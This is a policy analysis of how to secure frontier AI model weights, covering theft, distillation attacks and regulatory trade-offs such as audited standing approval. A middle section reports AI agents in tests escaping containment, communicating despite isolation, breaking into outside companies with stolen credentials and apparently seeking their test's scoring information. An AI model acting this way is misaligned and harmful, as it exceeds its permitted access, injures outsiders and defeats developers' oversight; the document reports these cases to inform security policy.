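Someone who steals a model's weights can copy them and leave the originals in place, so the kind of stocktaking that eventually exposed NUMEC's uranium losses would not detect the theft. The thief can also make any number of identical copies, whereas a uranium thief has only the limited amount taken. Since one copy of the weights can supply every criminal who wants it, the risk to everyone depends largely on the least careful developer.

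The thief may also be a foreign state. American law excuses reactor owners from defending against foreign enemies because the armed forces do that, but nobody has taken on that job for AI developers. In 2024 and 2025, experts judged that most developers could not stop a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic has since set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, which may have improved its defenses. There is little public evidence that states have stolen frontier weights, so the concern rests mainly on what their intelligence services want and can do.

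Defence contractors face the same attackers as AI developers, but the main victim of a theft from a contractor is also its customer. The Pentagon can write security requirements into a contract and refuse to buy from a company that neglects them. The people most at risk from a stolen AI model, such as patients at a hospital that criminals use it to attack, usually have no contract with the developer and no way to judge its security.

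### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a rival obtain much of a model's ability without access to its weights. Developers also use it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models through 16 million exchanges, in violation of its terms of service and its ban on use from China.

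Anthropic says the practice then grew. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* summarises a September report in which the company attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot alone. Moonshot allegedly used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass its own customers' questions to Claude, presented Claude's answers as its own, and kept Claude's reasoning as training data. This reasoning, which a model writes out before it answers, can teach another model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Xiaomi of similar rerouting, and said that SenseTime had trained on Claude conversations bought from data vendors.

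China's government rejects the American claims and has threatened "countermeasures" if Washington uses them to hold back Chinese AI. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claim that Z.ai had tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. American companies may also use distillation. The South China Morning Post has reported that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of its early training data.

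EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the accusers, American agencies and Anthropic, did not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. A laboratory can distil on a large scale and still owe most of its progress to its own engineers.

Developers can stop some distillation themselves. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by about 90% to 99%. The company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and made it harder to extract Claude's reasoning through networks of intermediaries. It reported a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. The same reduction would shrink a campaign as large as Moonshot's from 23 million exchanges to the equivalent of 230,000 to 2.3 million, which might still be useful.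 Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, and a company that buys conversation logs from legitimate customers does not need an account.

A better test of these defences would be whether the accused companies fall further behind. In November, Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that Chinese models, then three to six months behind, could fall nine months behind. But American officials had also tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Zhipu had reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. Because the voluntary and state controls tightened at about the same time, it will be hard to tell how much either achieved.

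### When the model breaks out

Like a chemical plant, an AI developer has to keep intruders out. It also has to contain its own models, because it tests and uses them as agents, systems that carry out long tasks by operating computers.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public library of AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test would score them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

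The other three companies' incidents also began in tests. Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and discovered that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta blamed a configuration mistake by Irregular, the outside company running the test. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites researchers who found that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had also got out of its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

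None of these accounts describes weights leaving a developer, even where an agent broke into another company. But a developer whose agents can get past the limits of a test has to consider whether they could also get past the defences around its weights. RAND's security levels describe outside attackers and disloyal employees, so a developer could reach a high level and still be vulnerable to its own agents.

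These accidents are discouraging because they harmed outsiders, and in two of the four cases somebody outside the developer noticed or asked first. But they may also make voluntary control more effective, because developers now have a growing record of small failures, as INPO had of reactor faults. An industry body could compare how often agents escape at each company and why, if members reported every case. It could not yet do this for weight theft, because too few cases are known.

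### What AI developers have in their favour

The Pentagon suspended outside assessments partly because it had too few assessors for tens of thousands of contractors. America has far fewer frontier AI developers, and a few good teams could inspect them all. According to the National Law Review, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop frontier AI. American organisations released 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones released 35, while no other country released more than eight.

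The computing sites are also large, expensive and hard to hide, so a company is unlikely to train a frontier model unnoticed. By contrast, a fertiliser depot in Texas stored dangerous amounts of ammonium nitrate without the regulator knowing the depot existed. The visibility of computing sites helps less after a theft, because running a copied model takes far less computing than training one.

AI developers also have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights. A frontier developer that loses its best model may lose much of what investors are paying for, whereas NUMEC risked only the price of its uranium. Anthropic's recent spending reflects these incentives. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, including some of its senior technical leaders, and began replacing outside software with its own. Amodei said no incident had prompted the changes.

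Securing model weights against theft protects a developer's revenue, but turning away customers who might misuse a model reduces it. A government can therefore expect companies' self-interest to do more to prevent theft than misuse, though companies will still spend less on preventing theft than the public needs.

A developer that hosts its own model has more control over it than sellers in the other industries have over their products. Anthropic took only hours to shut down two models in June. A DNA company that learns a customer lied has no way to destroy the DNA it has already shipped.

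Hosting a model also gives the developer records of how customers use it. Moonshot allegedly passed questions to Claude, including one from a user whom Anthropic judged likely to belong to the Chinese military. The user asked whether a person tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Few chemical companies learn this much about what their customers are doing. But the logs also contain sensitive information about ordinary users, so the developer has to protect the logs as well as the weights.

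Finally, the companies have technical skills that many governments lack, though people often overestimate the gap in some areas. AISI's tests include a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It has run American and Chinese models on the network and published how far they got. This is good evidence that a government can measure what models do, but weaker evidence about whether officials could design defences for a data centre full of new chips, where the developers and chip makers probably have a much bigger lead.

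### What protection buys when open models follow within months

Guarding closed weights achieves less if another company soon publishes an equally capable model. Estimates of how soon this happens depend on what people measure. AISI compared models on hacking tasks and simulated attacks. Barry also measured hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, which also has a broader index that combines many kinds of test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another general index and counted back from the day a model's weights came out to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

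| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General | Average of the best models since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the overall leader | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the American leader | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December |

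The lag of open models shows no clear trend. By AISI's measure, the lag in hacking ability narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen for models of early and mid-2025. Epoch AI had earlier put the general lag at three months on average, and by that measure it grew slightly. Some of the disagreement is only about which end date to use when calculating the lag. Kimi's lag went from 64 to 93 days because a month passed without a better open model.

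These figures also compare open models only with publicly available closed models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief who copied an unreleased model could therefore gain a bigger lead than the published lag.

Critics of strict controls can argue that a criminal willing to wait a few months does not need to steal model weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the safety nonprofit SaferAI found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology, and that it refused none of the dangerous tasks in the test. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper in AISI's tests on simulated networks, where one long run cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for the closed model that got equally far.

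Controls on closed models may also drive customers to open ones. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) reports an estimate that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, which offers many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. Most of that growth must have come before the June order against Anthropic, and low prices probably explain much of it. But the fear of losing access to an American model overnight gives customers another reason to switch.

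Strict safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face was under attack in July, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their guardrails blocked its requests, so it used one of Z.ai's open-weight GLM models instead. Open-weight models have other benefits that no hosted service fully matches. An organisation can run one without sending data to the developer, adapt it to its own work and be sure that nobody will withdraw it.

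The best argument for still guarding closed weights is that a delay gives defenders time to repair their software, which was also the purpose of Project Glasswing. Four to seven months is enough to fix many flaws, but it is much less useful where defences take longer to build. America's new rules on screening synthetic DNA, for example, do not take full effect until October 2027, and a model that greatly helped people make biological weapons would probably have an open equivalent before then.

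Protection still matters because it is part of the reason the lag has lasted. If anyone could freely copy the newest weights or distil the newest models, the lag would shrink towards zero. Nobody knows how much protection contributes, since chip shortages also slow Chinese developers.

An average may also not apply to the models that matter most. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A foreign intelligence service that steals such a model can use it immediately, so defenders get none of the extra months.

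Strict protection is therefore most valuable for unreleased and very new models, and becomes less valuable as open models catch up. A developer would find it hard to justify spending a third of its budget guarding a model when anyone can download an equally capable one. The January 2025 export rule followed similar logic in exempting closed models less powerful than the best open model.

### Could anyone slow the publication of weights?

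Protecting closed models would provide more time if dangerous open ones came out later or not at all. Export rules do little to delay or prevent open releases because they generally exempt published material. MacCarthy wants the American government's review of new models to cover open ones, and would ban those that fail. A common objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, but this reply is weak because a closed model's developer can close the user's account or repair the safeguard. A reviewer could answer the objection better by testing what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

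The other objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on files that spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. The size of the strongest open models supports his argument. Kimi K3, for example, is too big to run practically on a user's own computer, so an amateur would need to rent machines, but a foreign state or a criminal group with access to servers abroad would not. The ban would therefore work best against the least capable attackers, and MacCarthy accepts that going further would require China's cooperation.

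Özcan and colleagues prefer levels of openness to a choice between publishing weights and withholding them. Developers would release a model's weights only with credible evidence that people can manage the risks, and could give restricted access to models without such evidence. A voluntary rule of this kind would work only if every capable developer adopted it.

Companies may also publish weights less often for commercial reasons. Open models are expensive to train and bring in little money directly. Meta switched from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and Moonshot attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor. But companies can also return to publishing weights. OpenAI published GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed and later released the open-weight model gpt-oss. By August 2026, Meta was planning to publish the weights of a new version of Muse Spark.

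## Trading verified private controls for lighter state controls

Some government agencies inspect a company less often or require fewer licenses from it once it has proved that its own controls are good. The company agrees to do more than the law requires and to let officials check, and it loses the lighter treatment if its standards slip. Customs, workplace safety and export control all have such arrangements, and auditors have repeatedly asked whether the companies deserved the benefits. The arrangement is hard to copy for AI because a government can only relax controls it already has, and in late 2026 the American government has few binding controls on AI developers.

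### Trusted importers

After the attacks of September 2001, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) set up the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT) to keep weapons out of shipping containers without halting trade. According to GAO, member companies let CBP validate their security practices, and in return CBP inspects less of their cargo.

An importer applies by describing its own security, such as how it seals containers and vets staff. CBP reviews the description and checks the company's customs record and any intelligence about it. If nothing looks wrong, the benefits begin. Officers visit later to verify the description.

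A 2005 GAO audit, *Cargo Security*, criticised the practice of giving importers lighter inspections before anyone had confirmed that their security measures existed. It also found that the visits meant to confirm this were too weak to do so properly. Congress responded in 2006 by reserving the larger benefits for companies that had passed a visit. In 2008 GAO found that CBP had no systematic way to make sure members fixed the problems its officers discovered. GAO reported in 2016 that CBP had since created one.

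CBP also had trouble showing that it met its own commitments. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017) found that a new computer system had wrongly changed dates on members' records, making it harder for staff to carry out their checks. According to FedScoop, GAO also concluded that CBP could not tell to what extent members' shipments were inspected less often or faster than other companies'.

Companies have joined in large numbers anyway. CBP reported that members brought in over 51% of American imports by value in the 2023 fiscal year, according to GAO. Officers can then spend more time on the rest. But a container that officers seldom open is also a good place to hide drugs. CBP therefore tracks smuggling and other incidents involving members, and GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026) notes that CBP can suspend or remove a company after an incident. This would be harder for an AI regulator,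 because stolen weights are harder to detect than smuggled drugs.

### Safe workplaces and approved chip buyers

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace-safety law, has run its Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. A factory can apply if its injury rate is below its industry's average and it has a good system for finding and fixing hazards. OSHA sends a team to check before admitting the factory. OSHA then removes the factory from its list for routine inspections, although inspectors still come after a death or a worker's complaint. This avoids C-TPAT's early mistake of granting relief before checking.

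OSHA was less careful about checking whether members still deserved their status. In 2009 GAO looked at 30 member sites where workers had died and found no record that OSHA's programme staff had assessed whether the sites should stay in. Four years later the Labor Department's inspector general found that 13% of participants had injury rates above their industry's average or had been cited for safety violations. Most members met the standard, but their low injury rates are weak evidence that the programme made them safer, since OSHA admits only sites that already have low rates. Managers whose sites could lose their status over a bad year also have a reason to discourage workers from reporting injuries.

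Export officials have tried similar arrangements. BIS, the export-control bureau, once let exporters with an approved internal compliance programme make many shipments under a single licence. Since 2007 it has also approved some foreign buyers, mainly in China, as "validated end-users", who can receive listed goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, they must use the goods only for civilian purposes, keep records and let American officials visit.

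In 2008 GAO found that the United States had no agreement with China on how those visits would work. Without one, buyers were promising access that their government might not allow. GAO recommended suspending the scheme in China until there was an agreement. The Commerce Department disagreed, but the two governments reached an agreement in January 2009.

Approved buyers could lose their status without being accused of breaking its terms. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw validated status from the Chinese factories of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, saying that the status gave foreign companies an unfair advantage over American ones. The companies had to apply for licences again. An AI developer offered a similar deal could reasonably ask on what grounds the government could end it.

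### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues at RAND set out four ways to govern the security of frontier AI. Congress could set compulsory standards by law. The government could buy AI only from developers it has authorised. Companies could form a body to certify one another's security. Or they could continue to regulate themselves while the government offers technical standards, threat intelligence, mock attacks and staff vetting.

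| Option | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with public help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements that Mitch and colleagues based on their case studies and interviews. Nobody has tried any of the four on AI developers and recorded the results. The ratings are also imprecise enough that the study's summary puts the burden of industry certification in the lowest category, while a later comparison in the same study calls it moderate.

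The compulsory option would divide developers by how much computing they use for training. Those above 10²⁶ operations would have to withstand attacks by states and let government teams try to break in. Those below 10²³ would only have to register their models, meet basic standards and certify their own compliance. All developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. A developer that failed an inspection would first get a deadline, such as 30 days for a critical fault, and then face fines and perhaps a halt to training.

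The suggested penalties start at $100,000 for late reports and similar lapses. For a systemic failure, they start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day. The hypothetical developer in the earlier example could save about $358 million by choosing the level of security spending that was best for itself rather than for society. About 70 days of the heaviest fines would wipe out that saving, but a $500,000 penalty would hardly affect its decision. Whether the fines deterred underspending would therefore depend largely on whether inspectors could recognise a systemic failure.

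Authorisation for federal use is the option closest to the customs bargain. An accredited outside assessor would test the developer, and officials would then approve the developer for a fixed period, such as two years. During that period, the developer would scan its systems, report incidents and undergo a new assessment after major changes to a model. If it let problems persist, the government could suspend its approval and stop giving it new work.

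This option would be hard to apply to the most sensitive work. Mitch and colleagues suggest that models handling secret intelligence should have security equivalent to RAND's SL5, which developers are probably still years from reaching. Until then, an agency that applied the rule strictly would have no model to buy for that work. It would probably grant exceptions, and a developer with an exception has less reason to improve its security.

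Under industry certification, companies would know which measures were worth the money and could update the rules quickly, but nothing would force them to join. The American bodies that the researchers studied, including the electricity industry's NERC, had some power authorised by the government. An AI body would have to rely mostly on embarrassing its members into complying, and they could leave.

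The researchers are more confident about the need for outside checks than about which of the four options a government should choose. When the US health department moved from self-assessments to auditing a sample of organisations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for patient records. A government offering relief to AI developers would need outside checks under any of the options, and the payment-card scans show that the assessors need checking too.

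None of the four makes the trade fully explicit. Under the compulsory option, inspectors would more often visit developers with a history of reported problems, so a developer with a clean record would get some relief. But a developer can also keep a clean record by not reporting problems. A regulator could avoid rewarding this by basing relief on what its own testers find and by punishing unreported incidents much more heavily than reported ones.

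### One developer under two systems

An invented example shows what verified controls could save. Suppose that a developer brings out one major model and five smaller updates a year.

Under case-by-case licensing, the developer submits each of its six models to officials, who test it for 30 days and decide who may use it. The developer waits 180 days in total. If each review takes officials 400 hours, they spend 2,400 hours a year on this developer.

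Under audited standing approval, a team working for the regulator first tries to break into the developer's systems and checks how the developer tests models and vets customers. If the developer passes, it may release updates for a year as long as they are no better at hacking than the last model that officials tested. It gives five days' notice of each update and releases it unless officials object. The major model exceeds that limit, so it still gets the full 30-day review.

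The developer now waits 55 days in total, 30 for the major model and 25 for the updates. Officials spend 400 hours on the major model, say 1,000 on the audit and 200 on a surprise check, or 1,600 in total. With only four releases a year, the two systems would take the same amount of officials' time. With fewer than four, the standing approval would take more, so it suits companies that release often.

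The effect on safety depends on how good the developer's controls really are. Suppose 1% of a careful developer's updates have a serious flaw when they are ready for release, compared with 4% of a careless developer's. Suppose also that a full government review catches three in four of these flaws and the five days' notice catches none.

| | Case-by-case licensing | Standing approval |
|---|---|---|
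| Waiting time for all six releases | 180 days | 55 days |
| Officials' time | 2,400 hours | 1,600 hours |
| Flawed updates released by a careful developer | One in 80 years | One in 20 years |
| Flawed updates released by a careless developer | One in 20 years | One in 5 years |

A careful developer with standing approval is as safe as a careless one that needs a licence for everything. A government that accepts the risk from the licensed careless developer can therefore accept the risk of giving the careful one standing approval, which saves everyone a lot of time. But if the audit passes a careless developer by mistake, the public gets a flawed update every five years.

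The comparison leaves out two advantages of standing approval. A developer that needs a licence for every change must wait 30 days even to repair a safeguard that someone has just broken, unless officials make an exception. A release licence also does little to prevent theft, because the weights are worth stealing from the day training ends. An audit of the developer's defences covers the period before the licence is granted, including while officials are reviewing the model.

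The relief also gives the developer a reason to spend more on security. If each day of waiting costs $2 million, standing approval is worth $250 million a year. In the earlier model of security spending, the developer would spend $69 million if left alone. With this added reward, it would be willing to spend up to about $389 million to qualify. If it thought there was an even chance of losing the approval, as Samsung did, for reasons unrelated to its conduct, that limit would fall to about $255 million.

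Standing approval rewards a developer only if it would otherwise need a licence for each release. Without that requirement, the developer would not have to wait, and standing approval would be an extra burden. Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing, so American officials can offer relief only from a voluntary review and from the threat of another letter like the one from June 2026.

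### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and to prevent them from hacking other systems. Each company also agreed to have an internal team check these controls, an outside auditor assess them, and an independent committee of the board oversee both.

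The companies made no specific promise to protect their weights. Their four commitments concern what a model might do, so a company could meet all of them while a foreign intelligence service copied its weights. The outside auditor could look at theft too, but only if the company asked.

Each company hires its own auditor. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the government appoints no auditors and the signatories have not agreed on a common testing method. The agreement has no penalty for failure and no supervising agency, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that falsely tells customers it has met the terms might still face legal trouble, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims under existing law.

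Trump also said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other," according to Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). The terms give the companies little means of doing so, because they agreed to meet regularly and write standards but not to inspect one another as reactor owners do. Even the meetings carry some risk, since Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions antitrust suits that accuse developers of coordinating to slow AI development. Congress could protect joint security work from such suits, which would be a useful incentive for companies to accept outside checks.

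The accord's limited coverage is another weakness, since no Chinese developer signed it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign either, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Amazon had the most capable American open-weight model in December, by Raschka's index.

On 3 December, officials met the six companies and announced dates. CNA (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor, and announce how it would put its controls in place by the end of the year. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

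The dates are an improvement, since outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor. But the company may hire that auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will use. In that case, it could choose a lenient firm, or the auditor could help it write better standards. Outsiders won't know which happened unless the company publishes the auditor's findings, which the announced milestones don't require.

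On the same day, the Justice Department announced guidance for prosecutors on judging companies' AI compliance programmes, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). The guidance emphasises monitoring, independent testing and limits on what a system may do by itself. This is closer to a bargain, because prosecutors already consider such programmes when they decide whether to charge a company and how to settle a case. Good controls may therefore lead to lighter punishment after something goes wrong, but they do not reduce inspections or permit requirements beforehand, and the benefit matters little to a company that expects nobody to discover the problem.

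### Legal duties in Europe and the American states

European and state laws are more demanding than the Accord, although only some of them reward good controls.

| Law | Duty concerning weights | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Relief for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Protect the model adequately; the code sets detailed measures for unreleased weights | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Signatories can use the code to show compliance |
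| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan for securing unreleased weights | The state attorney general, who can sue | $1 million per violation | A federal rule on incident reports may replace the state's |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar plan | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | None for good security |
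| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Meet the standards of a private certifying body | The certifying body, approved by the state | Loss of the certificate | A defence in some lawsuits |

The European arrangement is closest to the trade in the weak claim. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter of the code must decide which attackers it aims to stop, including outside criminals and its own insiders, and choose defences to match. The detailed measures include encrypting the weights and keeping a list of every device that stores them. A model is exempt from these commitments if someone has already published the weights of a more capable one.

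The Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code, and that developers that haven't signed can expect more requests for information. It must also consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Signing therefore changes how closely officials look at a company, but the legal duty remains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

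Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and order a developer to withdraw one. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the largest possible fine is $1.5 billion. Developers therefore have good reason to want the relief. But the Commission learns about their security mainly from documents they send it, so it could repeat C-TPAT's early mistake and reward companies for describing their defences well. It could avoid this by using its legal powers to test the defences of a few signatories each year.

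California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that publishes a security plan and ignores it breaks the law. This is an advance on a voluntary framework, but the company writes the plan, and the state does not routinely inspect its defences. A developer must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so it could keep quiet about a spy who has copied a model but not yet used it.

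The law offers one form of relief: it allows state officials to accept a federal reporting rule as equivalent, so that developers who follow the federal rule also meet California's requirement. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it replaces one government control with another and gives no credit for a company's own security.

New York's law is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days under California's usual rule. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and, as Crowell & Moring note, adds safety audits to the disclosure and incident reports that other states want. How much these audits help protect weights will depend on whether the auditors attack the defences or read the company's policies, a difference that mattered a great deal in the chemical and payment-card industries.

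Senator Jerry McNerney's original version of SB 813 offered developers the clearest reward. Private bodies approved by California would certify developers, and certified developers would have a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. These bodies might compete for customers by being lenient, as the payment-card scanners seem to have done, while victims lost part of their right to compensation. Crowell & Moring reports that California has since enacted laws to validate AI auditors. These laws could make the auditors' certificates more trustworthy.

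### Self-policing, licensing and their critics

Trump told reporters that AI models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into" them, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He prefers to let companies police themselves and have law-enforcement agencies pursue people who misuse the models. His argument is strongest against detailed rules for data centres, which developers understand much better than officials do. It is weaker against testing, because American and British government teams already test models and the Accord depends on outside auditors being able to understand them.

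The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, worries that companies will use safety fears to win rules that protect them from competitors. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes his warning about a regulatory "moat" and the investigation he has opened into several leading developers. A revenue threshold like California's partly addresses this concern by exempting small companies. But standing approval could also shield large developers from competition, because an audit costs a small developer a much larger share of its income. The cybersecurity certification for defence contractors ran into this problem. Subsidising audits for smaller firms would reduce it.

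Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that smaller AI companies were also unhappy about rules that the White House had discussed with the leading developers and kept from everyone else. De Mooy's proposal to publish the thresholds and keep only the test methods secret would address much of their complaint.

Leaders of the companies that signed the Accord described it in different ways. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it a start. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety." Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants compulsory safety tests, said the way to address the risks was still under discussion (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

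Huang is right that some security work pays for itself, but security can still conflict with speed. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that executives had asked for faster testing. On Zuckerberg's point, the signatories agreed that turning their commitments into law might make sense "over time". They set no date or test for deciding when, so a company could call the Accord a start for many years.

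Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects self-policing and says only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm. Liability spares officials from having to choose the right defences, because a company that expects to pay for damage will look for them itself. It works less well for stolen weights, because a theft can go undetected and the damage can exceed what the developer owns.

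Other critics want the government to be able to stop a release. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, for compulsory incident reports, liability rules and a power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The usual objection is that officials would use such a power too often or against companies they dislike, and opponents can cite the June order as a good example. A law could limit this danger by including the published criteria, deadline and right of appeal that the June order lacked.

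Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, which makes legislation more likely. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a bill would still need Trump's consent. The main candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which would require internal risk management and independent evaluation. Lau and colleagues report that one of its sponsors, Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to strengthen incident reporting and to override only less strict state laws.

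The administration wants a federal law that overrides state AI laws and creates no new regulator, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Developers very much want a single set of rules, so overriding state laws may be the most valuable relief Congress can offer them. The administration's plan would give this relief to every developer, whether or not anyone had checked its security. Congress could instead exempt from state rules only developers that pass a federal audit with government-run attacks on their defences. States would object that a weak federal audit could leave their residents less protected than before. Congress could respond by letting state rules apply again to any developer that fails or refuses a test.
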